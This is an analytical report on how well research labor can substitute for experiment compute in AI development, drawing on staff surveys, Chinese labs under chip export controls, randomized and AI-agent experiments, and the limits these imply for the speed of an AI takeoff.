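Laboratories now ask their staff how much AI tools help them. According to METR, Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for its Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, and polled 130 on Slack for Claude Mythos. Such surveys measure at most a gain in labor, and converting that gain into an estimate of faster progress requires an assumption about experiment compute.

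In METR's own survey, which ran from February to April 2026, 349 technical workers estimated how much longer the same tasks would take without AI and, separately, how much AI increased the value of their work. The first measure, speed, tends to overstate the gain because AI can provide a 30-fold speedup on a task that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. The median estimate was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on the wording of the question.

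Another measure is the amount of code that staff produce. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* calculates that an eightfold increase in code makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive. Here σ describes how well coding can replace a researcher's other work, not how well labor can replace compute. If coding and other work are complements, people spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so an eightfold increase in code implies that coding speed rose more than eightfold. But a given increase in coding speed also raises productivity less, so the two effects almost cancel and σ has little effect on the result.

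The next table treats each of these gains as an increase in L, with experiment compute fixed and γ at 0.5.

| Stated gain in labor | Research effort at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (lowest median for value) | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 2 (highest median for value) | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 2.8 (from eightfold code output) | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.80 |
| 3 (median for speed) | 1.50 | 1.73 | 1.87 |

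An eightfold rise in code output thus becomes a 2.8-fold rise in labor and a 50% to 80% research speedup. For gains of this size, the choice between value and speed matters more than σ. Current productivity surveys are therefore nearly useless for estimating σ, because a small error in the measured labor gain would be enough to move the estimate from strong complements to strong substitutes.

In a study from early 2025, METR found that developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. In the 2026 survey, seven people each gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater increase in the value of their work. METR could examine the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier finding, reported the smallest gains of any group.

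Some respondents also confuse their own productivity with their company's progress. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters asked five current or former researchers at leading companies how much AI assistance was speeding up algorithmic progress. Four answers were between 1.05 and 1.3, and the fifth was 2. The forecasters concluded from other answers that at least two respondents had not understood the difference between a gain in labor and a gain in progress.

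This confusion can make σ look too high. If respondents report how much more work they would finish with 30 times the labor, and an analyst treats the answer as research progress, the calculation leaves out the experiment compute bottleneck. Asking managers about the whole company might help. METR recommends surveying managers or productivity specialists, who are more used to comparing the value of different people's work.

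Managers have never had unlimited labor, so questions about it are harder to answer than questions about a tenth of current compute, which some researchers have worked with. But someone who imagines losing 90% of their chips tomorrow will probably think of their current project, which may be impossible to finish. With a year to adapt, they could choose problems that need smaller experiments. A survey should therefore state how long researchers have had to adjust, since the same person could reasonably estimate much slower research for next week than for next year.

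## Chinese laboratories under chip export controls

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese laboratories have had years to adapt to a shortage of compute. The controls do not limit how many engineers a Chinese company can hire. Economists call this a natural experiment, because something outside the companies' control changes one input and leaves the other alone. In an ideal version, two laboratories would start with the same staff and chips, and a government would then take nine-tenths of the chips from one of them. If that laboratory hardly slowed down, its researchers must have found substitutes for experiments, and σ would be high.

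Such a comparison would add a good deal to Whitfill and Wu's panel, which has only two observations for DeepSeek. But in practice, restricted chips have got past the controls, and Chinese laboratories can copy their American competitors.

### The controls up to late 2026

Chinese companies have always had some access to advanced chips. Data centers in Southeast Asia have increasingly rented capacity to Chinese customers since 2022, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

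Washington also relaxed the controls for a time. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering sales of some older chips case by case. The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by May the department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. Many of these sales may never have happened, and Nvidia said in November that it no longer shipped H200s to China.

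A new rule then closed part of the rental route. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a license to supply any data center worldwide that will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The rule took effect on November 19, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports, so all the evidence below predates it.

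### How large the gap in inputs is

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute alone and Z.ai spent $216 million, over one-year periods ending in 2025. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. The true gap with Z.ai is somewhat smaller, because Z.ai's figure covers only the computing services it bought from other companies, not its own hardware.

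The export controls did not cause all of this gap. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), so it could not have matched OpenAI's budget even if it had been free to buy every chip it wanted. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Lower wages give a laboratory a reason to use less compute per researcher even without export controls. If wages are half as high and chips cost the same, a cost-minimizing laboratory uses 29% less compute per researcher at σ = 0.5, 50% less at σ = 1 and 75% less at σ = 2.

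The amount of labor one researcher supplies may also differ between laboratories. Epoch AI thinks the leading American laboratories probably have the best researchers, partly because they can pay more and often hire from competitors. It adds that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

The amount of labor matters because comparing laboratories can help estimate σ only if they differ in compute per researcher. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a tenth of its research labor would have a tenth of its research effort at any σ. The calculations below assume equal labor, which is the most informative case and the most favorable to the follower.

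### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The leading open-weight models in this period were Chinese, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI compared scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best available model was not clearly better. The average lag is six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the model it catches up with.

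Britain's AI Security Institute tested only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tasks and by nearly seven on a simulated attack on a company network.

CAISI (2026) used a broader set of tests and found a longer lag, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2 similar to a six-month-old model. The most recent of these estimates, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is from October and covers cyber skills.

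| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models in 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | about 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

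The lag does not seem to have changed much. Epoch AI's general estimate rose by a month between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's estimate, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, fell. Changes this small could easily come from the choice of tests.

### A slower pace or a constant lag

Suppose a follower has the leader's research labor but a tenth of its experiment compute, γ is 0.5, the pace of progress is proportional to effort, and neither laboratory grows. At σ = 1, the follower does 32% as much research as the leader. In a year it makes as much progress as the leader makes in 3.8 months, so it falls another 8.2 months behind. The compute exponent of 0.43 inferred from the *AI 2027* polls gives a similar result, with the leader progressing 2.7 times as fast as the follower.

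On these assumptions, the lag grows at every value of σ, by 5.4 months a year even if labor and compute are perfect substitutes. With σ between 0.5 and 2, it would have grown by 9 to 13 months between January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and May 2026. According to Interconnects AI, the lag on Epoch AI's index has instead stayed between about three and seven months since R1.

But real laboratories grow. If the leader's research effort triples every year, a follower with a third of that effort matches the leader's effort of a year ago. If this has been true for long enough, the follower's algorithms are also a year behind. Next year both laboratories will have tripled their effort, and the follower will still be a year behind, even though it gets less research done than the leader each month.

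The next table shows both cases. The last column is based on the assumption that staff and compute triple every year at both laboratories, which is close to the American leaders' growth rates.

| σ | Follower's research effort | Added lag per year if neither grows | Constant lag if both grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 9.8 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 32% | 8.2 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 43% | 6.8 months | 9 months |

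A constant lag is therefore compatible with any σ, and only its length is evidence about σ. The measured lags of three to eight months are shorter than all three predictions. If γ is two-thirds, the prediction for σ = 1 rises from 13 to 17 months, which is even further from the measured lags.

These predictions cover only algorithms, but a model's capability also depends on training compute. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute is 17 to 20 months behind on that measure. The predicted lag in capability then lies between the lags in algorithms and training compute, so it is at least nine months for any σ up to 2.

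The followers must be getting help from outside. One simple way to measure it is to treat all of it as extra experiment compute. The next table shows how many times its own compute a follower would need to keep its algorithms within a given lag.

| Lag | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 8 months | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

To infer σ from a six-month lag, we would have to know whether outside help was worth about three times a follower's own compute or about four, and nobody has measured it nearly that precisely. Uncertainty about the lag makes the inference even harder, because help worth 3.2 or 3.3 times the follower's compute fits a σ of 0.5 if the lag is eight months and a σ of 1 if it is six.

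The comparison is even weaker evidence about σ if research depends on near-frontier experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second regression. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that Z.ai could run about three-quarters as many experiments at the scale of its own models as OpenAI could at the scale of its models. With equal labor, Z.ai's research effort would be 86% or 87% of OpenAI's at every σ in the table. Its algorithms would then be less than two months behind, even if labor and compute were strong complements.

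### What DeepSeek did to save compute

DeepSeek is the best-known laboratory to have made up for a shortage of chips with clever engineering. Epoch AI credits it with great research taste and cites two of its methods. Multi-head latent attention compresses what a model stores about earlier text, so the model needs less memory. Group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning, scores several answers to a problem against one another, so a second model does not have to be trained to evaluate them.

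DeepSeek's final training runs were also small. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, against a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the OpenAI model it came close to matching on some benchmarks. Small training runs show that DeepSeek had efficient algorithms, which are an output of research, but they do not show that σ is high. To show that labor had replaced experiment compute, we would need to know that DeepSeek found these algorithms with fewer or smaller experiments than another laboratory would have needed.

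Some of the savings also came from progress across the whole field. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the original GPT-4 with less than a sixth of GPT-4's training compute, but it came out 21 months later. Algorithms would have to improve about threefold a year to explain that reduction, which is well within the 1.5- to tenfold range that Cunningham and colleagues list for the field.

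DeepSeek V4 Pro is harder to explain this way. It used about a seventh of the training compute that Epoch AI attributes to GPT-5, and CAISI judged the two models similar in capability. Because only eight and a half months separate them, matching GPT-5 with so little compute would require training efficiency to improve roughly 15-fold a year, faster than any estimate on that list. DeepSeek's researchers may have been exceptionally productive, or the model may have learned from the outputs of larger models, whose training compute is not included in its total. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is also speculative.

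DeepSeek's low prices suggest that it needs few chips to serve customers and can keep more for research, but its advantage over an American company that builds a model of the same quality seems modest at most. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar capabilities, and found DeepSeek's model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks and up to 41% more expensive on the other two. The gap was much larger in AISI's tests, where a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Opus is the more capable model.

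A shortage of compute can also change what researchers work on. Epoch AI suggests that it pushes laboratories to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while a leader has more to lose if an enormous training run fails. Labor can make up for scarce chips in this way, but in the CES formula the effect could appear either as a higher σ or as technical change that makes each chip more productive, and economists struggle to separate the two.

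Epoch AI still doubts that laboratories with little compute innovate faster overall. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. When DeepSeek publishes a method, competitors with more compute can use it too, so the gap in compute remains.

### Copying methods and training on outputs

Denain and Wu explain why a follower might need far less compute than a leader. A leader has many plausible ideas to test and must spend compute on all the experiments that fail, while a follower can often find out what worked. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps.

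Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so a follower that already knew everything OpenAI learned that year could have skipped the other nine-tenths. Perfect copying would therefore offset a tenfold gap in compute, even if research labor could not replace experiment compute at all (σ = 0).

Real followers save less than that. If they could skip most experiments, final runs would take a much larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, which fits the prediction, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Excluding the training compute for MiniMax's video model, Hailuo, lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not also exclude the experiments behind Hailuo. They consider the evidence inconclusive.

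The test would be weak even with better data, because a laboratory that saves compute by copying may use it for other experiments. Its final runs would then take the same share of its compute as before. A low share for final runs shows that followers still run experiments, but not whether they are exploring new ideas or working out the missing details of another laboratory's ideas.

Researchers have copied some AI advances quickly. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's version scored 80% on an accuracy measure where the original scored 90%, and it may have used about half the training compute. After OpenAI released o1, several other laboratories produced reasoning models within months.

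Copying would also explain why the lag stays constant. Epoch AI notes that even a lab that understood a new model on release day would have to train its own, which might take three months. A few more weeks to work out the details would bring the lag close to the four months measured in early 2026. The lag would then depend on how long copying and training take, not on σ.

Epoch AI doubts that copying methods helps followers much more than leaders, since leaders copy from followers too. It thinks training on a leader's outputs helps more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that the exchanges could amount to 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass on R1's skills to smaller models.

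R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs solved 72.6%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 28.9%. Epoch AI expects labs behind the leader to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to make models reason well across many kinds of tasks. It tentatively guesses that training on a leader's outputs can cut the compute needed for a broad set of skills severalfold, but not tenfold.

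A saving of "several times" covers most of the entries in the earlier table of outside help, which run from 1.5 to 5.3. Training on outputs could therefore by itself explain the measured lags at σ = 0.5, 1 or 2, without unusually good substitution. This comparison is approximate because the savings apply mainly to training a model, while the table is about experiments.

If Chinese companies keep up mainly by copying, their success is weak evidence of how far a million AI researchers could get on a fixed stock of chips in a software-only intelligence explosion. The laboratory leading such an explosion would have nobody to copy, so it would have to run the failed experiments that imitators can skip.

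### Unrecorded chips and favorable benchmarks

The compute gap could be smaller than it looks. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

Counting rented chips changes the results little for the industry as a whole. If remote access supplies a quarter of China's compute, an estimate that omits it is a quarter too low. Including it would narrow a tenfold gap to 7.5-fold and raise the follower's research effort at σ = 1 from 32% to 37%. The predicted lag in algorithms would fall from 13 to 11 months, which is still too long.

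A single laboratory could have much better access to compute than the average. This matters most for DeepSeek, which does not publish accounts like those of MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax rents all its R&D compute, so its $141 million should already include any it rented abroad. Cheap or smuggled chips could still mean that the money bought more compute than Denain and Wu's prices imply.

The measured lag is probably too short as well. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on tests that CAISI had fixed in advance, some of them private. On a public test of software repairs, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. The gap was wider on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in other languages, where V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. GLM-5.2 had a similar weakness and scored 42% on the private test.

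Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. Leading companies also withhold some of their most capable models, so the best public model may be months behind the best internal one.

The longer estimates are also open to objection. Interconnects AI points out that both CAISI and Epoch AI run coding tests with simple, standardized tools rather than the more elaborate ones developers train their models to use. This could change the ranking, though it is unclear which side it favors. A true lag of eight months or more seems quite plausible, particularly once unreleased models are counted. A lag that long would bring the data closer to the prediction for σ = 2 without any outside help, and less imitation would be needed to explain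 the data at lower values of σ.

### Separating substitution from imitation

One way to test whether followers are replacing experiments with thought or copying the leader is to compare how quickly they match different kinds of advance. If their researchers are replacing experiments with thought, whether the leader published its methods should make little difference. If they are copying, they should take longer to match advances whose methods the leader kept secret and whose outputs they could not collect. Several leaders now restrict access to some of their models, which could make this comparison possible.

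The first chance to test the two explanations may be the jump in cyber skills that AISI observed in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not matched it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while those models succeeded an average of 20 times. Three months is within the usual lag, so this result does not yet favor either explanation.

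Discoveries that followers make first would be better evidence of substitution, because the followers could not have copied them. Researchers could count the methods that leaders later adopted from laboratories with little compute, starting with DeepSeek's two methods, and compare that number with the research labor and compute those laboratories used. The comparison would have to include failed projects, or a few famous successes would make the laboratories look more productive than they are.

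The November 2026 rule might provide a cleaner natural experiment than the original controls, since some laboratories rent much of their compute abroad and others mostly use chips inside China. If the first group suddenly lost access while both groups kept their staff and could still read the same papers, any later difference in their progress would be due mainly to compute. A small loss would not be enough to estimate σ, because a laboratory that lost a quarter of its experiment compute would keep 86% of its research effort at σ = 0.5 and 87% at σ = 2. A laboratory that lost nine-tenths would keep 18% at σ = 0.5 and 43% at σ = 2, a difference large enough to measure if it did not respond by copying more.

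## Controlled experiments that vary labor and compute

A laboratory could learn more about σ by randomly assigning researchers and chips to its own teams than by observing how export controls affect its rivals. Ho and Whitfill argue that such experiments are now the best way to settle the debate, because existing estimates rely on poor data and extrapolate far beyond the conditions they were based on.

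The data on how software improves as research effort grows are limited. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that the Transformer took from computer vision. Counting staff and chips at the leading laboratories leaves out academic research. For software quality, researchers have only an average growth rate. The standard equation also puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it predicts almost instant progress if labor grows fast enough.

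Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Only the experiment with random budgets bears directly on σ, and that experiment would need at least three budget sizes, because a single ratio of outputs cannot determine both σ and γ.

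### Twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both

Cunningham and colleagues would ideally have laboratories give teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute, but they expect this to be expensive. Using AI agents as the labor would be cheaper. Their survey of managers, which asks about doubling researchers, compute, or both, would be cheaper still.

The question about both inputs is more useful than it looks. Call the three answers A, B and C. If σ is 1, then

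A = 2^(λ(1−γ)), B = 2^(λγ), C = 2^λ

and A × B equals C. If labor and compute are complements, A × B is less than C, because each input achieves more when there is more of the other to work with. If they are substitutes, A × B is greater than C. The test needs no estimate of γ, and it works even if researchers duplicate one another's work, because λ raises all three answers to the same power.

Very different values of σ predict similar results from a doubling, as the earlier figures for a doubled staff showed, so rounding a manager's answers to one decimal place could determine the estimate. With γ at 0.5 and λ at 1, answers of 1.3, 1.3 and 2 imply a σ of 0.41, answers of 1.4, 1.4 and 2 imply 0.86, and answers of 1.5, 1.5 and 2 imply perfect substitutes.

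### How large the changes must be

A randomized experiment has the same problem, because some teams do better than others for reasons unrelated to their resources. Suppose the natural logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 0.5 across equally equipped teams, so that a team one standard deviation above average produces about 1.65 times as much as an average team. The 0.5 is a guess, and real research may well be noisier.

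The laboratory divides its teams into four equal groups. One group gets the usual resources, one gets more labor, one gets more compute, and one gets more of both. The last column below shows roughly how many teams the laboratory would need for an 80% chance of telling a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1 at the 5% significance level.

| Increase in each input | Speedup from labor alone, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | Perfect substitutes | Teams needed |
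|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 2,260 |
| 4-fold | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.5 | 160 |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 | 28 |
| 30-fold | 1.94 | 5.48 | 15.5 | 12 |

No laboratory could run the first experiment, but a large one could probably run the third. Doubling the noise would require about four times as many teams. A λ of 0.5 would have the same effect, because it halves every effect on a logarithmic scale. Values of σ closer to 1 are also much harder to distinguish from 1. With tenfold changes, distinguishing Davidson's lower value of 0.83 from 1 would take about 460 teams.

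A laboratory can create a tenfold difference in resources without buying anything, by cutting some teams to a tenth of their usual compute and others to a tenth of their usual staff. When γ is 0.5, a cut is as informative as an increase of the same size. The laboratory would lose some progress, and the teams would need enough time to choose projects that suit their new resources.

Teams in one company may also share results. If a team with few chips can read the results of a team with many, its shortage will seem less harmful than a shortage across the whole company would be. Separating the teams would prevent this, but it would also remove some of the benefit of working in a large laboratory.

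### Experiments with AI agents

Experiments with AI agents avoid some of these problems. An experimenter can run identical copies of an agent many times, count their labor in tokens, and stop them from sharing results. Several studies in 2026 varied the resources agents could use, though none was designed to estimate σ.

In July, METR (2026) measured how much agents could improve results for a given amount of money in NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contestants have reduced the time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement; with a smaller budget, the agent would achieve more.

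To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contestants and had a language model judge the effort behind each change to the code. The results suggested that each 1% reduction in training time took about 16 hours of labor, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models then each worked on a recent version of the code, with up to $10,000 to spend over five days and constant access to 32 H100s.

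Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of the human labor needed for a 1% improvement. If that cost is $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon is $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon is $14,400.

Noise was a serious problem even on this well-defined task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will often keep one that was fast by chance. METR had to rerun each claimed improvement at least 40 times.

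The study cannot be used to estimate σ because it combines token and GPU costs into one total, and each agent chose how to divide that total. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The two human contestants had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs and made 25 improvements between them. The six improvements they described in detail took an average of 24 hours each. If the rest took as long, and their time is valued at $150 an hour, compute was roughly 7% of their costs. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

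If labor and compute are complements, compute's share of the budget should rise when labor gets cheap, as it did here. But the contrast is weak evidence about σ, because the contestants were paying for many of their own chips while the agents always had 32 available. METR also thinks its setup made the agents run experiments inefficiently.

That inefficiency seems to be common. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) found that agents used only 52% of their GPU time on work the answer needed. They spent 22% on unnecessary work and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. Asking the agents to finish faster or to keep every GPU busy did not solve the problem, but a better set of prompts and supporting code removed over 80% of the extra time.

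An agent that gets twice as many chips may waste more of them, so an experiment with agents could understate how much extra compute would help a competent laboratory. Pakhomov and colleagues also developed a simulated GPU that replays recorded training runs to the agent, which let them run hundreds of experiments without real chips. This could make such experiments much cheaper, but the simulator can presumably replay only runs that have already been recorded, which would limit its use for testing original ideas.

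### Varying labor while compute stays fixed

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to testing labor and compute separately. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight research tasks and up to 40 hours on a single H100 for each attempt. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. They scored each model by its compute multiplier, which is the compute the best human expert needed divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same result.

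They then varied how much one model, Claude Opus 5.0, thought about its experiments. In the most demanding version, the model had to generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. It made more numerical predictions, set out conditions for stopping experiments early, and searched the literature more widely. It was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as at its normal maximum effort, and its total cost was 53% higher.

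This is direct evidence that thinking can replace some experiment compute, but it is not very strong. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect. The extra thinking also cost more than the compute it saved. A 1.38-fold gain saves about 11 of the 40 GPU-hours, worth $28 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, while their figures imply that the extra thinking cost roughly $140 per run. A laboratory that could not get more chips might still accept that cost, and better software could make the thinking cheaper.

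Jaffe and Sherburn also recorded how scores rose over each run, so in principle their data show the effects of both labor and compute. But an agent that has used 20 GPU-hours has usually used only part of its tokens and has planned for a budget of 40. A clean test would give separate runs budgets of 4 and 40 hours, each with small and large limits on thinking. It should also vary the number of GPUs, because a longer run gives the agent more chances to learn from its results, while more GPUs only let it try more things at once.

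In the other agent studies, labor and compute are even harder to separate. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran one, two, four or eight agents for up to 72 hours on 30 data science competitions. After 24 hours, one agent ranked above 57% of human entrants on average, four above 71%, and eight above 72%. Each agent had its own GPU, so these figures show the effect of adding labor and compute together, not the effect of either alone.

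A side experiment by Hambardzumyan and colleagues comes closer to separating labor from compute. In runs with eight GPUs, they replaced the agents with simpler programs that could not test and correct their own work. This reduced the average ranking by 5.5 percentage points after three hours but by only 2.3 after 72. More compute seems to have partly made up for worse labor, as it would if the two were substitutes. But each ranking has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance, and gaps naturally shrink as rankings approach 100%.

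*PrimeScientist* (2026) compares agents with equal token budgets and finds that careful planning, which took 38% of its tokens, can give equal or better results with fewer research attempts. This suggests that thinking can replace some trials, but because the comparison does not vary both labor and compute, it does not show how the benefit changes as compute gets scarce.

Experimenters could randomize prices instead of quantities. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which an agent divides a single budget among generating data, training models and evaluating them. If experimenters also charged the agent for its own thinking, they could randomly vary the price of compute and measure how its spending shifted. This would be Whitfill and Wu's regression without its main source of bias. It would still assume that the agent spends its budget sensibly, which Pakhomov and colleagues give good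 reason to doubt.

The relative cost of labor and compute also differs greatly between these studies. GPU time accounts for most of the cost of METR's runs, but at most about a third of the cost for the best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's. Pakhomov and colleagues say tokens cost almost nothing compared with GPUs. An accurate measurement of σ for one task could therefore be a poor estimate of σ for another.

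### From small models to frontier research

METR chose NanoGPT partly because it resembles the early training of leading models. Muon, a method for updating a model during training, was invented on NanoGPT, and other developers have since widely adopted it. But a NanoGPT experiment takes minutes, and the size of a useful experiment stays the same throughout the contest, while at a leading laboratory it may grow with the largest models. A high σ on NanoGPT would show that researchers can replace many small experiments with thought, but not that they can do without large ones.

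Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that add to this doubt: pretraining algorithms have improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Repeating the four-group experiment with models of several sizes would show whether σ falls as models grow. Ho and Whitfill admit that a test at the largest scale would need a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

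Frontier research also lacks the clear scores that these tasks provide. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, but it suggests that agents learn less from each experiment when they have to decide what counts as progress.

Agents may also run out of ideas sooner than people would. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a truly new component. If extra agents achieve little because they all have the same ideas, an experimenter might wrongly blame a shortage of compute. The group with more of both inputs would help distinguish these causes, since extra compute would relieve a compute shortage but would not supply new ideas.

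One reader of Ho and Whitfill's essay doubted that their experiments were feasible and found it hard to imagine what useful data they would add to existing machine learning research. Published papers cover many algorithms, but they rarely report how many people and chips went into a result, including the failed attempts. The reader suggested instead studying the obstacles to automating research, such as how well AI systems generalize and keep learning. That would help predict when AI can supply the labor, but not how much the labor could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

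### What laboratories could publish

Companies already hold much of the information that outsiders have to guess. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish:

- staff numbers, split by seniority and between researchers and engineers
- spending on experiment compute over time and by area of research
- spending on inference for research
- the training compute of models released since 2024
- total R&D spending, with a price index to correct for inflation

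Companies would have to build the price index themselves, because chip prices keep falling while wages do not, and no standard index fits that mix.

These figures would improve estimates of γ and reduce the guesswork in the panel regressions, but they will need careful interpretation once agents do much of the work. *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) argues that agents' share of spending is a poor guide to the value of their labor and will generally be lower than their share of the value produced.

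A laboratory could learn about σ itself from decisions it already makes. Managers regularly move chips and people between teams, and the laboratory could record each team's resources and progress before and after every large change. It could also make some allocation decisions by lottery, for example when two teams have equally good claims to the same chips. Publishing only the relative changes would keep the research secret. A few dozen tenfold changes would be more informative than thousands of small ones.

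## How each estimate changes the forecast of an AI takeoff

The CES formula turns each estimate of σ into a limit on how fast research could go if AI systems supplied unlimited labor on today's chips. If σ is below 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero as labor grows, and research effort, F, approaches a ceiling of

γ^(1/ρ) = γ^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The table below lists the ceilings when γ is 0.5, which match those in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks. The last column shows how much labor a laboratory would need to get halfway to each ceiling.

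| σ | ρ | Ceiling, as a multiple of today's effort | Labor needed for half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | today's amount |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 | 6 times today's |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 14,000 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 280 billion times |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | none | – |

At σ = 0.5, laboratories already do research at half the maximum pace they could reach by adding labor without more compute. At σ = 0.91, that maximum is so high that no plausible number of AI researchers would get near it.

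The compute share, γ, matters almost as much as σ. At σ = 0.83, raising γ from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 412 to 6. With γ at 0.5, σ would have to fall from 0.90 to 0.72 to lower the ceiling that much.

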